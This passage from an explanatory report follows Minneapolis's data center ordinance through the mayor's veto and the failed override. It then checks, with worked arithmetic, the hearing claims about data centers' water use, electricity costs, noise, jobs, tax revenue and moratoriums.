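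Chowdhury said council approval would allow "an up or down vote that evolves with the industry". She did not think the council could ask residents simply to trust companies that had caused so much concern. Council approval would also let the council consider what each data center was for, such as AI surveillance technology. The August newsletter had given a more legal reason, which was that if the zoning code allowed data centers downtown, the council could not reject one based solely on community opposition. Supporters presumably wanted a separate vote so that the council could reject one on those grounds.

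Shaffer said she was not "pro-data center". She argued that when downtown property values collapse, "the tax bill doesn't disappear" but moves onto homeowners and renters. She thought a few small data centers in empty buildings could move some of it back downtown, and the city would also collect franchise fees from the utilities that served them.

Osman had opposed case-by-case approval all along because he expected Frey to veto it. Whiting had also recognized the risk of a veto in his April scorecard. Discussing an eviction ordinance that Frey had vetoed, he compared passing such a measure without the mayor's support or nine votes to "a Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in football, and added that a veto restarts a process that can take weeks. In November, nine days before the moratorium was due to expire, he voted for an ordinance that had neither the mayor's support nor nine votes.

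### Frey's veto and the failed override

Frey vetoed the ordinance the following week, objecting that the last-minute changes would create "a de facto ban" on data centers (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*). In his veto letter, he wrote that case-by-case approval would lead to "arbitrary rule making". He said he would sign the framework staff originally presented to the council, which he called one of the strictest in the country (MPR News, 2026, *Data center regulations will go before Minneapolis City Council again next month*).

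The council added the amendment on the day of the vote, but the planning commission had already recommended the same thing, and the committee had debated it three days before the vote.

Frey's complaint about arbitrary decisions was stronger. Carver's city attorney had given a similar warning about bans, because courts can strike down a zoning decision that has no reasonable basis. Chowdhury's surveillance example shows the problem, since zoning deals with how a use affects the land and people around it, and a server's noise doesn't depend on what it computes. The city might have trouble defending a refusal based on a data center's customers. The council could reduce that risk by tying its votes to written standards, as Champaign County's draft does, but it would give up much of the freedom that supporters of the amendment wanted.

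Frey's term "de facto ban" was an exaggeration, since a council majority could approve any project, but his concern was reasonable in practice. Six members had voted for either a ban or council approval on November 9. If all six opposed a project, the developer would need the votes of all seven other members. Few companies would pay for architects and engineers with those odds, particularly when another city might offer clear rules.

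The council met again on November 20 and failed to override the veto. The ordinance had passed with seven votes and an override needed nine, so supporters had to persuade two opponents in eight days, which was unlikely. The moratorium ended the next day with no new rules in place, as McBride (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*.

By then the council could not have extended the pause either, because the deadline for the hearing that state law requires had passed. The council could have tried to introduce a new moratorium, which would have taken effect immediately without Frey's signature, but a court might well have treated it as an extension of the old one.

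### What an applicant could do in the gap

The moratorium had never applied to downtown data centers under 350,000 square feet, so nothing changed for them on November 21. The veto left them with fewer restrictions than any of the proposed ordinances would have imposed. Developers of larger downtown projects, or of data centers anywhere else in the city, could again apply under the existing zoning code. Staff would have to fit each data center into one of the older categories that Chowdhury had complained about.

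An application filed in the gap could still be subject to the new rules. Under the state's usual 60-day deadline, the city would have until about January 22 to act on an application filed on Monday, November 23. If new rules took effect before then, staff could probably apply them, because Minnesota courts have generally not treated filing an application as enough to lock in the old zoning.

A developer would be much safer with a data center already in operation. The City of Minneapolis' *Zoning Code* (2023) allows a use that lawfully exists when the rules change to continue even if it no longer complies. Nobody could put up a new building in a few weeks, but a company might be able to install servers in one that already had the necessary power and cooling.

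The city has sometimes been more lenient. When it replaced its zoning code in July 2023, it continued to apply the old code to anyone who had already submitted a complete land use application. Projects with a building permit and all their environmental approvals could also go ahead if work began within 90 days. If the next data center ordinance contains a similar clause, a complete application filed in the gap could keep a project under the earlier rules. It could also give a developer a basis for threatening to sue, as QLevr did in Inver Grove Heights.

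The largest projects would also need an environmental review. Minnesota requires one for data centers above certain thresholds, and no government body can issue a final permit until it is complete. Priscilla Villa-Watt of the state's Environmental Quality Board told Daily Planet DC that the requirement also covers expansions that need a permit. The board cannot enforce the requirement directly, so the agency responsible for the permit must. A developer who needed a review would have had almost no chance of finishing it before the council's next vote.

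No developer is known to have used the gap by early December. That may be because the new rules were only weeks away, or because anyone who wanted a smaller data center downtown had been free to apply all along.

### The replacement ordinance

On the day the override failed, the council sent a new data center ordinance to the planning commission. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance* described this as a step to fast-track new rules. The commission is due to hold a public hearing on December 14, and the council expects to vote on December 17. The process would take 27 days, while the first ordinance took almost six months from the study order to the vote.

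The city's stated goals for the new rules are still to define data centers, limit their size and location, require reporting of energy and water use, and reduce noise. The main uncertainty is whether the council will again insist on approving each project. The title of a video attached to CBS News's report mentions a deal for downtown data centers with a size cap and no council vote on each one. That may refer to the replacement, but it also fits the committee's November 9 compromise.

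A version without the council vote would need fewer additional supporters. The seven members who passed the first ordinance could pass it again, but Frey would presumably veto it, and they would need two more votes to override him. The six who voted no need only one more vote to pass rules that he would sign. Whiting is the obvious person to ask, since he has repeatedly argued for measures that can pass the first time.

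In the fall, the planning commission wanted both the 50,000-square-foot cap and a council vote on each project, and it may recommend them again. The council does not have to follow that advice, but it would have only three days between the hearing and the vote to settle any disagreement. If the council and Frey agree on December 17, Minneapolis will have gone about four weeks with neither a pause nor data center rules. A second veto would extend that gap into 2027.

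## The claims made at the hearings and the evidence on them

At most of the hearings, residents warned that data centers would drain water supplies, raise electric bills and hum all night. Supporters cited jobs and tax revenue, and some said a pause would scare off investors. Most of these claims are true of some data centers but not others, usually depending on the cooling system, the size of the project and the terms of its electric contract. Residents often had to argue without knowing any of these details.

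### Water and the two ways to cool a server

Evaporative cooling runs warm water from the building through a tower open to the air. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the operator has to replace it. The rest is reused. In a closed loop, the same coolant circulates through sealed pipes, and chillers, which work like large air conditioners, pass the heat to the outside air. According to the Graham Sustainability Institute, closed-loop chillers need little or no water, but they use more electricity than evaporative systems and currently cost more.

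The phrase "closed loop" can be misleading because a developer could truthfully use it for a system that consumes a lot of water. A sealed loop inside the building can transfer its heat to an evaporative tower outside. Champaign County's draft rules address this by also capping total water use at 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour.

The county's cap is strict compared with the water that evaporative cooling can use. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour its computers used. A center running at 100 MW around the clock would evaporate about 940,000 gallons a day, while the cap would allow it 127,000. A 24 MW center cooled the same way would evaporate about 225,000 gallons a day. Deep Green, which planned a center of that size in Lansing, promised to use about 1,400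 gallons a day.

A hyperscale data center can use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. Whether a community can supply that much depends on its water system. For the Great Lakes Water Authority, which serves the Detroit area, it would add half a percent to a combined maximum demand of about a billion gallons a day. Lowell's water plant could not supply it even after the city doubles the plant's capacity to three million gallons a day.

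Virginia has more data centers than any other state. A 2024 study by its legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that most of them used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Residents were right to ask about water, but they needed to know a data center's cooling design and daily water use to judge whether to worry.

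Closed-loop cooling also moves some of the water use to power plants, usually in other communities. Most American power plants use water, so a data center that needs more electricity uses more water indirectly. In 2023 the country's data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly and 211 billion through the electricity they used, according to figures the Graham Sustainability Institute cites.

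Wastewater got less attention at the hearings. Evaporative systems can discharge water with altered acidity and high concentrations of the chemicals used to control bacteria, which a small treatment plant may not be equipped to handle. Closed-loop designs discharge very little. Will Hollingsworth correctly said in Ravenna that a closed loop sometimes needs flushing, but that is a small problem compared with the daily discharge from an evaporative tower.

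### The 5,000 gallons a minute in Champaign

CU-CitizenAccess reported in April that the National Petascale Computing Facility, an 88,000-square-foot supercomputer building at the University of Illinois, uses up to 5,000 gallons of water a minute on days with high loads. The article doesn't specify whether the building consumes that water or only circulates it. If the building consumed it all day, the total would be 7.2 million gallons, which can't be right for several reasons:

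- It is nearly one and a half times the Graham Sustainability Institute's figure for the thirstiest hyperscale sites, and this is one university building.
- Over a year, it would come to 2.6 billion gallons, or about 15 percent of what all the data centers in the country consumed directly in 2023.
- Evaporating that much water would remove about 770 MW of heat. That is more than half the power planned for the entire OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township.

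The published figure makes sense as the amount of water circulating through the building, rather than the amount consumed. If 5,000 gallons a minute pass through and warm by 10 degrees Fahrenheit, they carry away about 7 MW of heat, which is plausible for a supercomputer. A cooling tower evaporates roughly 1 percent of the water for each 10 degrees of cooling, so the building would lose about 50 gallons a minute, or 70,000 gallons on a busy day, plus whatever the operator drained to keep minerals from building up. True consumption is therefore probably closer to 1 percent of the published figure than to the full amount, though the 10 degrees is an assumption and the university's water meter would give a more accurate number.

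According to the article, large data centers also consume water "at much higher rates". Some do, but the supercomputer figure isn't evidence of that, and a large center with dry cooling might use less water than the university does.

### What 24 MW means in households

Deep Green's data center would have drawn up to 24 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would have used 210,240 megawatt-hours. That is as much electricity as about 20,000 average American homes, which use about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year each, or about 26,000 Michigan homes, which use around 8,000.

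Both figures are upper limits, because data centers rarely run at their maximum all year. At an average of 70 percent of maximum, the equivalents fall to about 14,000 and 18,000 homes.

Comparisons between data centers and homes quickly go out of date. Jim Chilsen of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, told CU-CitizenAccess that the largest data centers can use as much energy as about 100,000 homes. By the same arithmetic, that is a steady 120 MW. The Saline Township campus, at 1,400 MW, would use as much as almost 1.2 million homes if it ran at full power, and 1,400 MW is more than 4 percent of Michigan's total generating capacity in 2024. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.4 percent of the nation's electricity in 2023 and that the Department of Energy expects them to use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

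### How a data center changes other people's bills

In Lowell Township, a Consumers Energy executive said data centers would lower rates, while residents in several places expected their bills to go up. Either can happen, because much of an electric bill pays for power lines, substations and other things that cost the same however much electricity people use. A new customer helps pay for them but may also require the utility to build more.

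Imagine a small utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs that sells a million megawatt-hours, and a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. A 24 MW data center then connects and runs at full power:

- **Before it connects:** fixed costs come to $100 per megawatt-hour, and the household pays $1,050 a year toward them.
- **No upgrades needed:** the same costs are spread over 21 percent more electricity. The household pays $868.
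- **Upgrades cost $30 million a year and everyone shares them:** the household pays $1,128.
- **The same upgrades, but the data center pays for them:** the household pays $868 again.

In this example, the data center raises other people's bills if the shared upgrades cost more than about $21 million a year, so neither side can tell from the project's size alone whether those bills will rise.

The best evidence for the utilities' view is a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which compared retail electricity prices across the states. States where electricity use grew typically saw rates fall relative to the others, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. The study covered growth of all kinds, over a period when much of the grid had spare capacity, so it is weaker evidence about a 1,000 MW campus that needs new power plants. Some of the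 causation may also run the other way, with falling prices attracting more demand.

The evidence for the residents' view comes mostly from places with many data centers. The Virginia commission found that existing rates divided costs fairly, but projected that growing demand would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's costs by 2040, not counting inflation.

In Ravenna, Leo Diamantis also made a good point about the price of generating capacity. When demand in a capacity auction rises faster than supply, the price goes up for everyone, even if a data center pays for all the power lines it needs. The independent market monitor for PJM, which operates the grid in Ohio, northern Illinois and other places, estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction.

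The Graham Sustainability Institute notes that household electricity prices have been rising faster than inflation across the country because of the cost of maintaining and expanding the grid. A rising bill near a data center therefore doesn't prove that the data center caused the increase.

### Special rates for large users

Utilities and state regulators have responded with large-load tariffs, which are separate rates for very large customers. These typically require a long contract, a minimum payment even if the customer uses less power than it requested, and a fee for leaving early. Without such terms, if a utility built a substation that took 30 years to pay off and the data center it served closed after five, the utility's other customers would pay the rest.

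The tariffs also discourage speculation. Developers sometimes ask for power in several places before choosing one, and if a utility believes all the requests, it will plan for far too much demand. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that these tariffs are spreading, but that the way utilities make a profit makes speculation harder to curb. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason to doubt a customer who wants a lot of new equipment.

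A large data center qualifies for Michigan's newer sales tax exemption only if it buys electricity at a rate that keeps residential customers from subsidizing it, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. The state's Public Service Commission can also attach conditions when a utility asks it to approve a special contract with a data center.

Special rates often exclude smaller projects. A bill that New Jersey lawmakers sent to the governor in the summer covers data centers of at least 50 MW (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Deep Green's project would have been well below that threshold, as would anything Ravenna's landowner could have built with 32 MW.

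### The federal law on data center energy costs

Congress took up the same problem twice in the fall of 2026. In September the House voted 417-3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make users of 100 MW or more pay for the infrastructure they need. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported the principle but objected to applying it only to data centers. The objection is reasonable because a factory with the same demand would put the same strain on the grid. An energy research firm quoted in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

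Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked that bill in the Senate because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). He was also a sponsor of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much broader measure. The Senate passed it 62-33 on November 19, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The House agreed 249-176 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). President Trump signed it into law on December 3.

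Most of the act is about speeding up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The part on data centers directs federal regulators to make large ones pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades that serve them, Edwards reported. States can use the money to lower rates for existing customers. Utilities must also report their electricity sales to data centers separately, which in a few years should make arguments like the one in Lowell easier to settle.

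Heinrich's office expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate comes from *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures. The paper predates the Senate vote, and its estimate can't be tested until the rules exist.

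The extra $35 billion works out to $3.5 billion a year. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 130 million households and none to businesses, the average household would save only about $27 a year. The estimate also covers only transmission, not the cost of capacity auctions such as PJM's.

Environmental groups opposed the act. Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry" that would help fossil fuel plants connect to the grid, according to Edwards. Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the act does limit environmental reviews and lawsuits over permits. He expects new lobbying over how much data centers must pay, because federal agencies now have to write the details. Residents worried about a project in 2027 may therefore not yet be able to rely on the act to protect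 their bills.

### Noise

In Ravenna, Donald Rankin warned about low-frequency sound that people cannot consciously hear. Evidence from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, gives his warning some support. Such sound bothered some neighbors there, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute, and noise is one of the main complaints in the county. Data centers make noise continuously, mostly with fans and chillers, and constant noise can bother neighbors more than the changing noise of an ordinary factory.

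The Graham Sustainability Institute gives no decibel readings from Loudoun. Readings from one site would not transfer easily to another, because they depend on the equipment, its position on the roof and the distance to the nearest house. The numbers in Champaign County's draft can still be checked against some general principles of acoustics.

Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and by about 20 when the distance grows tenfold. The draft requires a data center to be at least 1,000 feet from a neighbor's main building and has a placeholder limit of 45 decibels, about as loud as a refrigerator in a quiet room. A data center that just met the limit at 1,000 feet would measure about 65 decibels at 100 feet. A long building with hundreds of fans would be worse for neighbors than this suggests, because its sound fades more slowly at first.

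The meter setting may matter more than the decibel limit. Most noise ordinances use a scale called A-weighting, which gives less weight to low pitches because people hear them less well. It subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a deep hum. A 70-decibel hum at that pitch would register as about 44 decibels and pass the county's placeholder limit, but it could still be audible a mile away on a quiet night.

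Illinois's existing noise regulations, the task force's other option, set separate limits for different pitches, including very low ones, so they would probably restrict a hum that a single 45-decibel limit would allow. Under either option, the county could ask developers for night-time noise readings from homes near a similar operating data center. Those would be more useful than a computer model of a data center that hasn't been built.

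Backup generators are louder but run only during tests and outages. The Graham Sustainability Institute suggests getting the testing hours in writing, and Champaign County's draft already limits those hours.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The vast majority of data center jobs are temporary construction jobs, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. The institute found estimates of permanent jobs ranging from dozens to hundreds per site, and it was unclear how many of those jobs local residents could fill.

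The Virginia commission reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center there took 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction. Afterward it had about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Deep Green's promise of 15 permanent jobs in a much smaller building is consistent with those figures.

To qualify for Michigan's newer tax exemption, a data center must invest at least $250 million in equipment but create only 30 jobs that pay well above the local median. Those minimums work out to more than $8 million of investment per job, close to the ratio for Deep Green.

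Opponents were therefore right that data centers employ few people for their size and cost. Their complaint that construction jobs are temporary is weaker. If the Virginia building averaged half its peak workforce over 18 months, construction would provide 1,125 person-years of work, which its 50 permanent employees would take more than 22 years to match. Kevin Sage, who leads the building trades council around Champaign, had good reason to object when people dismissed construction jobs because they end.

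A union leader warned that Champaign County's pause put thousands of jobs at risk, a claim that is harder to defend. A campus with several buildings could employ thousands at its peak, but no company had applied to build one, and a one-year pause delays construction work without necessarily canceling it.

CU-CitizenAccess reported a state estimate that data centers created 4,000 to 8,000 construction-related jobs in Illinois. If those jobs came from the projects that received nearly $1 billion in state tax breaks, Illinois gave up about $125,000 to $250,000 in tax revenue per job. Some of those projects would surely have gone ahead without the tax breaks.

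### Local tax revenue after the tax breaks

Property tax revenue is the best economic argument for hosting a data center. The Virginia commission looked at five localities with mature data center markets and found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent of local revenue to 31 percent, in Loudoun County. A township with one campus shouldn't expect the same result as Loudoun.

The revenue also shrinks as equipment ages. For tax purposes, Michigan values servers at 60 percent of their cost in the first year but only 8 percent when they are seven years old, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. If a company spent $1 billion on a campus in Lowell Township, half on buildings and half on equipment, the city and township would collect about $6.3 million in the first year. If the buildings kept their value and the company replaced no equipment, that would fall to about $4.2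 million once the equipment was seven years old, and the township's share would fall from $2.4 million to $1.6 million.

Companies do replace servers, and each new batch starts again at 60 percent. Revenue would therefore rise and fall, so relying on it for permanent salaries is risky. Local officials can ask for a guarantee. The developer of a solar project in Dickinson County, Michigan, promised to pay a minimum property tax even if the state later changed its valuation tables, and the Graham Sustainability Institute recommends the same kind of guarantee for data centers.

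The sales and use tax exemption costs the state a lot, though it doesn't reduce a township's property tax. At Michigan's 6 percent rate, the exemption on $500 million of equipment is worth $30 million. That is more than the city and township in the example would collect in the first four years, and the company could claim the exemption again when it replaced the servers. The state loses this revenue only if the company would have come without the exemption. Because 36 states offer tax breaks, Michigan might lose some projects if it offered none, but nobody can tell which ones.

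Refusing local tax breaks, as Champaign County has done, keeps more of the revenue. But in Michigan, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute, a developer's promises to a community are easier to enforce when they were made in exchange for a subsidy, and the same may be true in Illinois. A county that offers no subsidy would have to put its demands in zoning standards or permit conditions, and the law limits what those can cover.

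### Whether a pause drives investment away

Business groups in Lansing and Minneapolis said investors would take a moratorium as a sign to go elsewhere. A pause stops some projects while it lasts, but it is harder to tell whether the investment returns afterward.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The developer in Howell Township withdrew soon after the pause began, but Microsoft supported a pause in Dorr Township, where it already owned land, and Nodiac approached Champaign County during the county's moratorium. Deep Green left Lansing before the city had a moratorium, so organized opposition and an uncertain vote can be enough to end a project.

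In the University of Michigan's survey, far more local governments had a pause than had heard from a developer, so in most places there may have been no developer to drive away. Tim Daman of the Lansing chamber was right that a city can't know which companies never contacted it, but for the same reason his claim is almost impossible to test in a single city.

A good test would compare towns that paused with similar towns that didn't, and follow both for several years. It would have to account for differences that existed before the pause, since towns often pause because a project or angry residents have already appeared. Most of these pauses are less than a year old, and a large campus takes years to plan and build, so the long-term effect is not yet known as of December 2026.

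Heinrich opposes moratoriums for a different reason. He thinks they push data centers "to the places with the lowest standards", probably communities with the least ability to resist, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. He assumes that pauses move investment, and he offers no measurements either. The assumption is plausible for developers who care most about speed, but developers also need transmission lines, fiber and land, which the next town may not have. If he is right, a pause could work well for the town that adopts it and still do harm overall.

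### Whether a pause protects a town from lawsuits

Amy Young argued in Champaign County that a year of research protects a local government in court. She is partly right. The Graham Sustainability Institute advises that zoning conditions in Michigan must be reasonable and based on facts, and a moratorium gives a town time to gather those facts. Saline Township had no data center rules to defend when developers sued, and it settled.

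But a moratorium can also lead to a lawsuit, as it did in Eagan and Inver Grove Heights. Those two cases and Lordstown's victory in Ohio are too few to estimate how often towns win, especially since threats settled quietly may never reach the news.

The risk is greatest when a developer is already seeking approval, as QLevr was in Inver Grove Heights. A town that wants the protection Young described should pause before a developer files and keep the pause short. It should use the time to collect evidence about water, noise and power that it could show a judge.
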